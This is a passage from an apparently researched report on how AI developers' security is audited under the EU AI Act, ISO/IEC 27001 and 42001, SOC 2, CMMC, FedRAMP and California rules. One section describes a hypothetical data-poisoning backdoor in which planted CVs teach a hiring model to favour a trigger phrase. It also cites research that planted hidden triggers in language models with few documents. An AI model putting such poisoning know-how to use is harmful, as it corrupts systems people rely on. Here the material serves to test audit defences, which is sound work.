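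After approval, the provider must tell the notified body about planned changes to the quality management system, and the notified body decides whether to assess it again. The notified body also carries out periodic audits to check that the provider still uses the approved system. It can visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its AI, and run further tests. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits, but the Act limits certificates to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, after which the provider needs a reassessment.

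This procedure resembles ISO certification with more legal force, but few providers have to use it. Among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, as the Parliament and Council confirm in recital 43 of the 2026 amendments. Providers of systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and the other listed uses follow Annex VI, under which they check their own quality management system and technical documentation. No outsider has to review either before the product goes on sale, although authorities can investigate later. Naderi and colleagues were therefore wrong to tell their audience that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need a third-party assessment.

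Even biometric providers can choose self-assessment if they fully apply harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Those standards have to cover the requirements for the system itself, so EN 18286 alone is not enough. If the companion standards, such as those on risk management and cybersecurity, are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, biometric providers will have to use a notified body.

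AI in Annex I products follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law. This often involves a notified body, as with many medical devices, but the European Parliament and Council explain in recital 20 that a manufacturer keeps any choice the product law gives it to rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body when it adds high-risk AI. To prevent a shortage of assessors, the amendments let notified bodies that already work under product laws assess AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for these products begin, so notified bodies will need a separate AI designation to continue.

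Frontier developers could face a different examiner, the European Commission. The EU's AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission is responsible for carrying out any third-party assessment such a system needs before it goes on the market. The public would still learn little about most frontier models from the Annex VII audits, because they apply to particular high-risk products and not to a developer's research clusters as such.

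### Security control lists for AI

None of these standards contains the detailed list of AI security controls that Ee and colleagues wanted in 2023. Several organisations have since begun to write such lists, some more detailed than others.

The project closest to their proposal is a set of overlays from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The overlays adapt the government's general catalogue of security controls to AI by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. An August 2025 concept paper proposed five, for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The one for developers is the most relevant to model weights. American assessors already have written procedures for testing the underlying controls. But the concept paper is only a plan, so a company cannot demonstrate compliance with it.

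NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less detailed. Its preliminary draft of December 2025 suggests which outcomes in the agency's general cybersecurity framework, such as knowing what equipment one has, deserve priority when AI is involved. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. A security team could use the profile to decide what to work on first, but an auditor would need more specific criteria to judge whether the team had done enough.

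The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) released its baseline for AI cybersecurity as a finished European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026, building on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Each principle has specific provisions, some of which are binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, while others are recommendations. EN 304 223 is not one of the harmonised standards that CEN-CENELEC is writing for the AI Act, so following it does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act.

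The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the longest list of controls. Its AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and lists data poisoning and model theft among its threats. It divides responsibility among cloud companies, model providers, application builders and customers, which helps when each assumes that another has dealt with a risk. The Alliance also publishes guidelines for auditing the controls.

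### Poisoned training data as a test case

A hypothetical attack shows how differently these documents would guide an auditor. A company trains a model to rank job applications. It buys 200,000 CVs from a supplier, whose freelancers label each one as strong or weak. One freelancer labels every CV containing an odd phrase as strong, and adds several hundred fake CVs with the same phrase. The finished model then gives a high rank to any applicant whose CV contains the phrase. Ordinary accuracy tests show nothing unusual because the phrase does not occur in the test data.

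Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor would start with the statement of applicability. If the company has selected the controls on acquiring data, checking its quality and recording its origin, the auditor would ask for the procedures and some completed records. A file stating that the CVs came from an approved supplier might be enough to pass, even though it would not identify the freelancer who labelled them.

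Under EN 18286, the auditor would examine the evidence for this particular hiring tool, including which version of the data went into the version now on sale, what the company checked when the data arrived, and which tests the model had to pass. Under Article 15, the auditor would also ask specifically about poisoning, and the company's general accuracy figures would not be enough to answer that. But hiring tools fall under self-assessment, so the auditor may be one of the company's own employees.

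The ETSI standard is particularly practical on data poisoning because it allows for the possibility that a developer may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires developers to document where they got public data and how they use it, and recommends recording at least the address and the date. A company that applied the same rule to purchased data could check a later warning about a supplier against its own records. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has separate controls for preventing and detecting poisoning, recording where data came from and checking its integrity. An auditor using it would ask how the company looks for suspicious patterns in labels and what it did when it last found one.

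NIST's general catalogue contains controls on provenance and the integrity of information. An assessor could use them to ask for a digital fingerprint of the dataset, taken on delivery, and compare it with the fingerprint of the training data. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the file inside the company. The comparison is worth making, but it would not detect this attack, because the freelancer corrupted the data before delivery and the fingerprints would match.

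Reading a sample of the CVs would not help much either, because attackers may need very few bad examples. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported planting a simple hidden trigger in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents. An auditor who read 100 of the company's 200,000 CVs at random would probably see no fakes, or one at most, and would have no reason to notice the phrase.

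A drill would be more informative. The auditor picks a freelancer at random and tells the company to assume this person is malicious. The company has to find every CV the person labelled, every model trained on those CVs and every customer using one of those models, and explain how it would retrain or withdraw the models. If the supplier never recorded who labelled each CV, the company fails at the first step, even if all its policies are in order.

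## How certification audits and SOC 2 reports are carried out

Whether an outside auditor would run a drill like this depends on how much the auditor knows about AI, what the rules require and how many days the audit lasts. Customers of AI companies mostly see two products of outside audits, ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports.

### From the accreditation body to the certificate

A national accreditation body examines a certification body and accredits it for a particular ISO standard. The certification body appoints a team to audit the company, and other people at the certification body decide whether to issue a certificate. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, but IT Governance warns in *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs* that these have no official standing in any country.

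Three standards apply to certification bodies. One of them, ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers certifiers of every kind of management system. It sets the three-year cycle, bars auditors from making the certification decision, and bars certification bodies from selling clients advice on the systems they certify. Much of the standard's wording appears in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body.

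ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for information security. ISO (2024) issued the current edition to replace one from 2015, and according to ANSI, certification bodies had until 31 March 2026 to apply it to all their clients. It contains a binding method for calculating how long an audit takes. It also sets requirements for auditors, which the Hong Kong Accreditation Service turned into questions in its *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)* (2025). Every auditor must know all the requirements of ISO/IEC 27001. The team as a whole must know all the controls in its annex and be able to trace signs of an incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The checklist doesn't mention AI, but the team must know the current technology that matters for security, which at an AI developer ought to include training clusters and model weights.

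ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the equivalent standard for audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard (ISO, 2025). Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. One year is little experience for someone who has to question the people who train frontier models. ISO/IEC 27006-1 also used to require four years, but its 2024 edition requires only "sufficient" experience. The team can bring in technical experts, who may advise but not audit. During a transition period, lead auditors can count three ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of the three AI audits they would otherwise need.

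To become accredited, a certification body shows which part of its procedures meets each clause of these standards, and the accreditation body's assessors review what it submits. Its clients must also allow those assessors to watch audits. HKAS expects each certification body to evaluate every auditor at work at least once every three years. These checks cover the auditors' methods, such as whether the team asked for the access logs.

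### The three-year cycle

Suppose the invented 400-employee company applies for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate after the first year of its management system. It states the scope it wants, its sites, the work it outsources and whether a consultant helped build the system. The certification body then asks whether the company will withhold any records as too sensitive. NABCB notes that in an AI management audit, such records could include source code and raw data. If the auditors cannot audit the system adequately without the withheld records, the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access. A frontier developer has good reasons to limit who reads its training code, so how much the auditors learn can depend on this negotiation.

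Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors read the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In their report, they warn the company of anything they might later record as a nonconformity. HKAS advises against holding the two stages back to back, because companies usually need time to fix the problems found in stage 1.

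In stage 2 the auditors check, usually on site, whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and read records. One auditor might ask an administrator to display the accounts on the research cluster, then trace a few back to the managers who approved them. The rules don't require auditors to attack anything. They would normally read the record of the security team's test with the dummy file rather than try to smuggle out a file themselves. The company also knows the dates in advance, so it has time to fix problems before the auditors arrive.

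The auditors also examine the risk assessment, including how much risk the company has decided to accept. HKAS tells certification bodies to make sure this level fits the client's business objectives. An auditor who follows that instruction would not object to a level that suits the developer but exposes other people to the consequences of a theft.

When auditors find a nonconformity, they must cite the requirement and the evidence, but they may not suggest the cause or the remedy. ISOQAR's *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained*, a certification body's guide, defines a major nonconformity as a total breakdown that leaves the company failing a requirement. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can add up to a major one. Seven forgotten accounts on one cluster would probably be minor. If the auditors found another 11 in the code repository, they could reasonably decide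 that the whole process for removing access had broken down.

A company can receive a certificate while it still has minor nonconformities. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity, but for minor ones the certification body only has to accept the company's plan to correct them. Some certification bodies are stricter. *6 Factors That Can Affect Your ISO 27001 Timeline* (2022), from the American certification body Schellman, tells clients to correct minor nonconformities before certification as well. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage.

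The certificate is normally valid for three years. Some certification bodies had been issuing one-year certificates to make sure clients paid for the next audit, but European Accreditation (2026), the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, ruled that certificates must show the full three-year cycle.

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and the second follows in the next year. Each covers internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and the company's response to earlier nonconformities, but only some of the controls. Between audits, the company must promptly report major changes, such as a new owner or a change in the scope of its operations. The certification body can also visit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or a change. Before the three-year cycle ends, a recertification audit examines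 the whole system and its record over that period.

A certification body must suspend a certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, refuses the scheduled audits or asks for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the company solves the problem, the certification body restores the certificate. Otherwise it withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to leave out the part that failed. A developer with serious problems on its research cluster could therefore have that cluster removed from the scope and keep a valid certificate for everything else. A theft of weights would lead to suspension only if the certification body concluded that the theft exposed a serious failure of the management system.

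There are no obvious public data on how often certificates are suspended. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to give the status of a particular certificate to anyone who asks, so a customer can check on an individual developer. The standard does not require the body to publish totals, which outsiders would need to calculate a suspension rate.

### How many days the auditors have

Audit time depends first on the number of people working under the organisation's control within the scope. IT Governance reproduces the table from the 2015 edition of the rules, which gives 15 auditor days for an initial audit of an organisation with 276 to 425 people. The current edition appears to keep the same numbers. A worked example in European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)* (2024) gives 13 days for 150 people and 10 days for 50, as in the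 old table.

Certification bodies can cut audit time by up to 30 per cent where circumstances justify it. According to Schellman, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the initial audit, and recertification takes about two thirds as long. For a 400-person developer, that gives the following totals.

| Audit | Standard time (auditor days) | Minimum time (auditor days) |
|---|---|---|
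| Initial audit, stages 1 and 2 | 15 | 10.5 |
| First surveillance audit | 5 | 3.5 |
| Second surveillance audit | 5 | 3.5 |
| Recertification audit | 10 | 7 |
| Total over three years | 35 | 24.5 |

If 400 people each work 220 days a year, they work 264,000 days over the same three years, or about 7,500 for each day the auditors spend. The initial audit is also short relative to the list of controls. Fifteen eight-hour days come to 120 hours, so auditors who examined only the 93 controls in the annex would have about 77 minutes for each. In practice they have less, because they also have to plan the audit, interview management and check clauses 4 to 10.

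The table is only a baseline. Schellman lists factors that change the audit time, including how critical the information is, how many technologies the company uses and how much software it develops. Most of these would lengthen a frontier developer's audit. A new rule in the 2024 edition can shorten it. When many people do identical work, the certification body may count only the square root of their number. In a 2024 answer on how to count staff, European Accreditation restricts this to simple, repetitive tasks. If 225 of the 400 employees did nothing but label data, they would count as 15, and the total would fall to 190. This would shorten the audit by only one day, to 14 days.

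Headcount is a poor guide to how much work it takes to audit the protection of model weights. A few dozen people may look after weights that were very expensive to produce, yet they add almost nothing to the company's headcount. If the research cluster and the 60 people who run it had their own certificate, the table would allow 10 days to audit them. In a company-wide audit, they share 15 days with everyone else. A separate certificate would therefore be a fairly cheap way for a developer to have outsiders examine the protection of its weights closely. At the €750 to €1,400 a day that IT Governance estimates, 10 days would cost at most €14,000.

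Auditors have to find out whether the company checks itself competently and corrects what it finds, but they do not have to repeat its checks. They can learn a lot about this from a few well-chosen cases, which makes the short visits easier to defend. Thirty-five days may well be enough to show that a management system works, but it is far too little time to search a developer's infrastructure for weaknesses that a skilled attacker might use.

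### What a sample can reveal

Auditors can't look at every login or every approval, so they take samples. If a control fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that one randomly chosen case is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n cases in a sample are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the auditor finds at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that managers at a large developer fail to cancel access in 2 per cent of transfers between teams. An auditor who sampled 25 transfers would find at least one failure about 40 per cent of the time, and one who sampled 60 would do so about 70 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, the auditor would need to sample 149 transfers. Even if managers failed to cancel access in 10 per cent of transfers, an auditor who sampled 25 would find no failures about 7 per cent of the time, so a clean sample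 does not rule out frequent failures.

The formula works for faults that recur, but some of the worst faults in AI security may exist only once. If a developer has 200 servers and a researcher has left an unprotected copy of the weights on one of them, an auditor who inspects 25 at random has a one in eight chance of inspecting that server, while an attacker who scans all 200 will find the copy.

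The auditor also has to sample from the accounts that actually have access. At the invented company, 19 accounts could reach the weights and 7 of them should have been closed. A random sample of 5 of the 19 would have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of those 7. A sample from the approved list would include none of them, whatever its size, because they were not on it.

Good auditors improve on these odds by using judgement as well as random selection. For companies with several sites, ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires auditors to choose sites using both methods and to visit every site with significant risks before certification. The same approach makes sense within a site. An auditor who knows how models leak would look first at test clusters, recent transfers and accounts used by software. At the end of the audit, the team must tell the company that the conclusions are uncertain because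 the evidence came from a sample. The audit report must include the same warning, but customers usually see only the certificate.

### How SOC 2 reports differ

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the rules for SOC 2 reports, which cover service providers. Its criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria describe aims, such as restricting access to authorised users, and the company designs its own controls to achieve them. ISO/IEC 27001 gives companies much the same freedom.

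The company's management first describes the system, including its services, infrastructure, software, staff, procedures and data. It also signs a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitable. The accountant then examines both and gives an opinion.

In a type 1 report, the opinion covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. An accountant who examined the invented company on 30 April could have correctly approved the design of its new access rules, even though the company later forgot to close some user accounts over the summer. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year. The accountant would sample the researchers who changed teams during that period and check when each one lost access to the weights.

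A type 2 report lists each control, the test the accountant applied and the result. When a control did not work as described, the accountant records an exception, for example that 2 of 25 employees in the sample kept their access after a transfer. The opinion can still be favourable if the accountant decides that other controls made up for the lapse. If the company missed one of the criteria, the accountant normally qualifies the opinion or, in a serious case, makes it adverse. Customers who read only the opinion at the front will miss the exceptions further back.

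A SOC 2 report contains far more detail than a certificate, but fewer people are allowed to read it. The accountants' rules restrict it to customers, business partners and others who know enough to interpret it, and companies usually require readers to sign a confidentiality agreement. The public can see at most a SOC 3 report, a shorter version that omits the tests and their results.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | SOC 2 type 2 report |
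|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Certification body | Accounting firm |
| What it concludes | The management system meets the standard | The description is fair, and the controls were suitable and worked |
| Time covered | Valid for three years, with surveillance audits | A past period, often up to a year |
| Faults a customer can see | None on the certificate | Exceptions found in the tests |
| Who can read it | Anyone the company shows it to | Customers and others with permission |

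A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, and no accreditation body backs it, although people often call a company that has one "SOC 2 certified". The report has no expiry date. Companies usually commission a new one every year and cover the gap between reports with their own letter stating, without independent verification, that nothing important has changed.

Many companies have both a certificate and a type 2 report. The report is better evidence of whether a particular safeguard protected the weights last year, provided it covers that safeguard, while the certificate is better evidence that the company keeps looking for new risks.

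### How to read the scope

A certificate's scope might read "development, operation and support of the Example API and Example Enterprise, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3.1". The two named products set the boundary, but "development" could mean writing the software around the model or training the model itself. Certificates must name the locations they cover, so it may help to check whether they include the place where the company trains its models. If that doesn't settle the question, the customer should ask for the statement of applicability and check that it is the version named on the certificate.

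HKAS points out that a company can obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate even if none of the controls it considers necessary come from Annex A. A mention of the annex therefore does not mean that all 93 of its controls are in place. A certificate that refers to a list of controls must state that the auditors did not use the list to assess conformity.

Even if the research cluster is outside the scope, the weights have to travel from there to the servers that run the product. ISO/IEC 27006-1 requires auditors to check that the company's risk assessment covers such connections with services outside the scope, so a customer can fairly ask how the assessment addresses that transfer. The rule for AI management systems goes further and, according to NABCB, requires the certification body to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". A developer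 probably could not leave out training under that rule, although a certifier might still treat the security of the cluster as a matter for ISO/IEC 27001.

A SOC 2 report might be titled "Report on the Example API system relevant to security and confidentiality, 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026". This title gives the system, the categories and the period. Availability is not among the categories, so the accountant did not examine whether the service stays online. The company's description shows which infrastructure belongs to the system, and a reader interested in model weights can check there whether it includes training clusters and storage.

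The description also names important suppliers. Under the "carve-out" method, the accountant leaves out a supplier's controls, and the report states only what the company expects of that supplier. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountant examines the supplier's controls too. If a developer keeps its weights in a rented data centre and its report uses the carve-out method, the customer would need the data centre's own report to learn about the guards and locks there.

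### What OpenAI and Anthropic have covered

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and offer customers SOC 2 type 2 reports on their commercial services. OpenAI's page describes its certificate in terms of products, and Anthropic's help article doesn't state its certificate's scope, so outsiders cannot tell from these pages whether the certificates cover research and training systems.

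Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had also obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman issued it, with accreditation from ANSI's accreditation board, so anyone can trace the chain from accreditor to developer. The audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so its requirements for AI auditors did not yet apply. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would run until about January 2028, and the recertification audit before then should follow the newer rules.

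A certificate for ChatGPT or Claude should cover the protection of at least the copies of the model weights on the company's production servers, since the service can't run without them. It is less certain whether the certificate covers models the company has not released, which may be its most capable and may exist only on research and training systems.

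## Security assessments required by government buyers and privacy law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to have their security certified, but some outside checks are compulsory. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a certification scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Cloud services that hold federal data need an assessment under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). California requires yearly cybersecurity audits of companies that handle a lot of personal information. All three combine set criteria, a repeated assessment and a signed statement that carries legal penalties if false.

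| | CMMC | FedRAMP | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Defence contractors that hold non-public government information | Cloud services that hold federal agencies' information | Companies above set thresholds for revenue and personal data |
| Criteria | 15, 110 or 134 requirements, depending on the level | 156, 323 or 410 controls on the traditional route | 18 areas of security, where they apply |
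| Who assesses | The company, an outside assessor or the government | An accredited outside assessor | An independent auditor, who may be an employee |
| How often | Yearly at level 1, otherwise every three years | Yearly | Yearly |
| Between assessments | Yearly affirmation, and reports of cyber incidents within 72 hours for sensitive information | Monthly scans and a list of unfixed weaknesses | No routine reports to the regulator |
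| False statements | False Claims Act | False Claims Act and criminal fraud law | Perjury and privacy fines |

### CMMC for defence contractors

Level 1 of CMMC covers routine contract information, such as an unpublished delivery schedule. Level 2 covers sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon part, and applies the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the programmes that capable state attackers are most likely to target. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that subcontractors need a CMMC status only if they handle such information themselves.

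At level 2, self-assessments and outside assessments use the same criteria. The assessor reads documents, interviews staff and tests systems, then starts from 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most unmet requirements. The score can be as low as −203. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional status if its remaining gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them. Government assessors conduct the level 3 assessments.

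A level 2 or level 3 status lasts three years, and every year a senior official must affirm in a government database that the company still complies. The affirmation doesn't require a new assessment, so it is much weaker evidence than a surveillance audit, but a false one can be expensive. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) explain in a law firm's briefing, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, that the False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. The Act covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, and employees who report a fraud can receive a share of the money.

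According to the Justice Department's March 2025 announcement, the contractor MORSECORP reported a security assessment score of 104 in 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct the record until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

Liability does less to prevent honest mistakes. In the hypothetical company described earlier, managers believed 12 people had access to the model weights, but 19 accounts did. An official who relied on the monthly report would probably have signed a false affirmation without being reckless. An outside assessor who counted the accounts would have found the error. Fuentes and colleagues mention industry reports that outside CMMC assessments had also found export-control violations the contractors didn't know about.

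For now, few contractors will get that outside check through CMMC. Phase 1, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025, according to the Department of War (2025). Phase 2 would have generally required independent level 2 assessments for relevant contracts from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July. Some buyers had already asked for these assessments. A Navy notice of February 2026 about submarine maintenance, quoted in PreVeil's *Is CMMC already in contracts?*, called for one every three years.

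CMMC was therefore still in phase 1 in December 2026. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* bar procurement officials from requiring an outside assessment during the suspension, although Fuentes and colleagues write that the department can still demand one at its discretion. The procedures also require officials to remove existing requirements for outside and level 3 assessments from solicitations and contracts. The government can still carry out selected assessments itself, and the underlying security duties remain in force. DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* that a Florida assessment firm has since sued, arguing that the department bypassed public rulemaking.

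### FedRAMP for cloud services

FedRAMP lets federal agencies reuse one another's security reviews. On the traditional route, a cloud provider implements controls from NIST's general catalogue, and it must implement more if a breach could do more harm. An accredited assessor tests the controls, and an agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the service.

The assessor returns every year to test a core set of controls and some of the others. Services at the moderate and high levels also need a yearly penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors don't have to run penetration tests. Every month the provider sends agencies new vulnerability scans and an updated list of unfixed weaknesses. It generally has 30 days to fix a serious weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a minor one. An agency can withdraw its authorisation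 if the provider falls behind.

Outside assessors can still be deceived. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with fraud and obstruction over a cloud platform. They allege that she hid from assessors that controls were missing and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a route called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. On the old route, a provider might describe its login rules over several pages and attach screenshots. Under 20x, it writes software that reads the settings of every account and repeats the check every few days. The independent assessor examines whether the software tests what the provider says it does. Providers also no longer need an agency to sponsor them. FedRAMP piloted the route with low-risk services, then with moderate-risk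 ones.

Checking every account removes the sampling problem, but the software can only check systems it is connected to, so it would still miss a copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

Several AI services have FedRAMP authorisation through the large cloud companies. Microsoft announced in 2024 that Azure OpenAI Service had received FedRAMP High authorisation in its government cloud. In 2025, Google announced the same level of authorisation for Anthropic's Claude models on Vertex AI, and Amazon announced it for certain Claude and Llama models on Bedrock in its government cloud. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritising AI chat services that federal employees could use for routine work.

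These authorisations cover the cloud service that runs the model. The FedRAMP assessor does not examine Anthropic's training clusters, which are a separate system and may hold the same weights.

### California's yearly cybersecurity audits

The California privacy agency's rules, in effect since 1 January 2026, apply to companies whether or not they sell to the government. Unlike audits under Federal Trade Commission orders, the audits these rules require don't depend on an earlier failure. A company must have a yearly audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its yearly revenue exceeds about $26.6 million and it handles personal information on at least 250,000 Californian consumers or households, or sensitive personal information on at least 50,000 consumers. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude almost certainly meet the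 second condition.

Companies with revenue above $100 million in 2026 must finish their first audit report by 1 April 2028. Those with revenue of $50 million to $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones until April 2030.

The auditor can be an employee if they are qualified and impartial and did not build or run what they audit. The head of an internal audit team must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity, and that executive also decides the auditor's pay. This gives the auditor some protection, though less than the board-level reporting that Schuett recommends for frontier developers. The auditor may not rely mainly on what managers say, and must list the evidence behind each finding. The areas to examine include logins, encryption, logging and penetration testing.

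The company keeps the audit report and sends the agency only a certification that it completed the audit. An executive signs the certification under penalty of perjury, and can do so truthfully even if the auditor found serious gaps. The agency can ask for the report, but someone there would first need a reason to.

The audit is meant to protect personal information. Under a California law in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Language models can sometimes reproduce names, addresses and other details from their training data, so an auditor could reasonably treat the weights of such a model as within the audit's scope, including copies on a research cluster. A company might disagree, and the first reports aren't due until 2028, so this reading is still untested.

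### Costs, assessors and small firms

The defence department estimates that an outside level 2 assessment costs a small contractor about $105,000, including preparation and three years of affirmations, or about $35,000 a year. The safeguards themselves cost more. Fuentes and colleagues put the first-year cost at $148,200 for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one. The US Government Accountability Office reported in January 2024 that agencies' and providers' estimates of FedRAMP costs ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

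Assessors are also scarce. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that there were only around 100 assessors and that experts thought the programme needed thousands. When the department wrote the CMMC rule, it expected about 76,600 companies to need an outside level 2 assessment. If each company were assessed every three years, 100 assessment firms would each have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly five a week. The phased start would have spread the first round over several years, but a queue was likely.

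Small firms object that they cannot spread these costs over many contracts, so some will stop bidding for defence work. A firm that needs a certificate to win its first contract also has to pay for it before knowing whether it will earn anything. Fuentes and colleagues report that the US Small Business Administration warned that costs could approach $600,000 for a single firm and that more than 100,000 small businesses were affected.

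The government has responded to complaints about the cost of CMMC in two different ways. When it wrote the rule, the defence department argued that contractors handling sensitive information had been obliged to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017. On this view, CMMC added only the cost of proving compliance, and a firm that complained about the cost of the safeguards was admitting that it had not put them in place as promised. In July 2026 the department largely accepted the complaints. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that the scheme created "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses. Davies added that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, but that strong security remained "nonnegotiable".

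The department then asked industry for comments. More than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Yet many of the costs they described would remain even without outside assessments. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, says that internal summaries of 997 replies often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion about which information needs protection. Some replies also named assessment fees. The suspension saves $105,000 for a firm that already meets the requirements. A large firm that still has to build its defences saves much less than half of its total bill, and a small one saves about 40 per cent.

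The earlier reply is therefore better on the cost of safeguards, but it doesn't solve the shortage of assessors or help a firm with little cash. The department's task force has discussed more targeted remedies, such as clearer labelling of sensitive information, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of phase 2, though Hive Systems stresses that these were only options. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents were still working towards level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

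The objection is weak for frontier developers, who spend billions of dollars on computing power, but stronger for a start-up that adapts an existing model for the Navy and runs it on a few rented servers.

### Section 1513 and AI developers

CMMC protects the government's information, but the weights of a commercial model normally belong to the developer, so a developer could comply fully and still leave its weights outside the assessment. Congress tried to close this gap with section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025.

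AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must address risks from insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to a system's weights, source code, training data and development methods. The secretary must then change the procurement rules to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems for the department to follow the framework.

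The requirements must become stricter as the harm from theft or tampering grows. For the most capable systems, Congress wants protection against highly capable attackers. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command. ISO/IEC 27001, by contrast, lets a company decide which attackers to prepare for. Section 1513 covers only what the department acquires, so a developer's newest, unreleased model would benefit only if it shared a protected cluster with a model the department had bought.

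Section 1513 requires the framework to extend existing schemes as far as feasible, and it names CMMC, so the department would not have to invent new scores, databases and affirmations. However, the section doesn't require outside assessment. If the department extended CMMC in its present form, an AI developer could grade its own protection against foreign intelligence services, and a company official could affirm the result each year. The developer would risk a fraud case if the official lied, but an official who overestimated the company's defences in good faith would probably face no penalty.

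The department must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this requirement with a January 2026 strategy memo by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, which includes the line "speed wins". They expect that Congress may have to press the department to take the risks seriously.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, which was due by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC took years to move from an act of Congress into contracts. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a finished framework or a binding contract rule, and it was unclear whether Congress had received the June report. The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments has also made CMMC a less settled scheme for the department to build on.

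Work on the department's own use of AI has a firmer timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the neighbouring Section 1512 orders a security policy for AI used inside the department. A review of current practice was due by 31 August 2026. In October senators from both parties proposed further oversight of the frontier models the department buys. Their bill would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but the accompanying guidance would be voluntary, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

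## What frontier AI laws and the EU code of practice require

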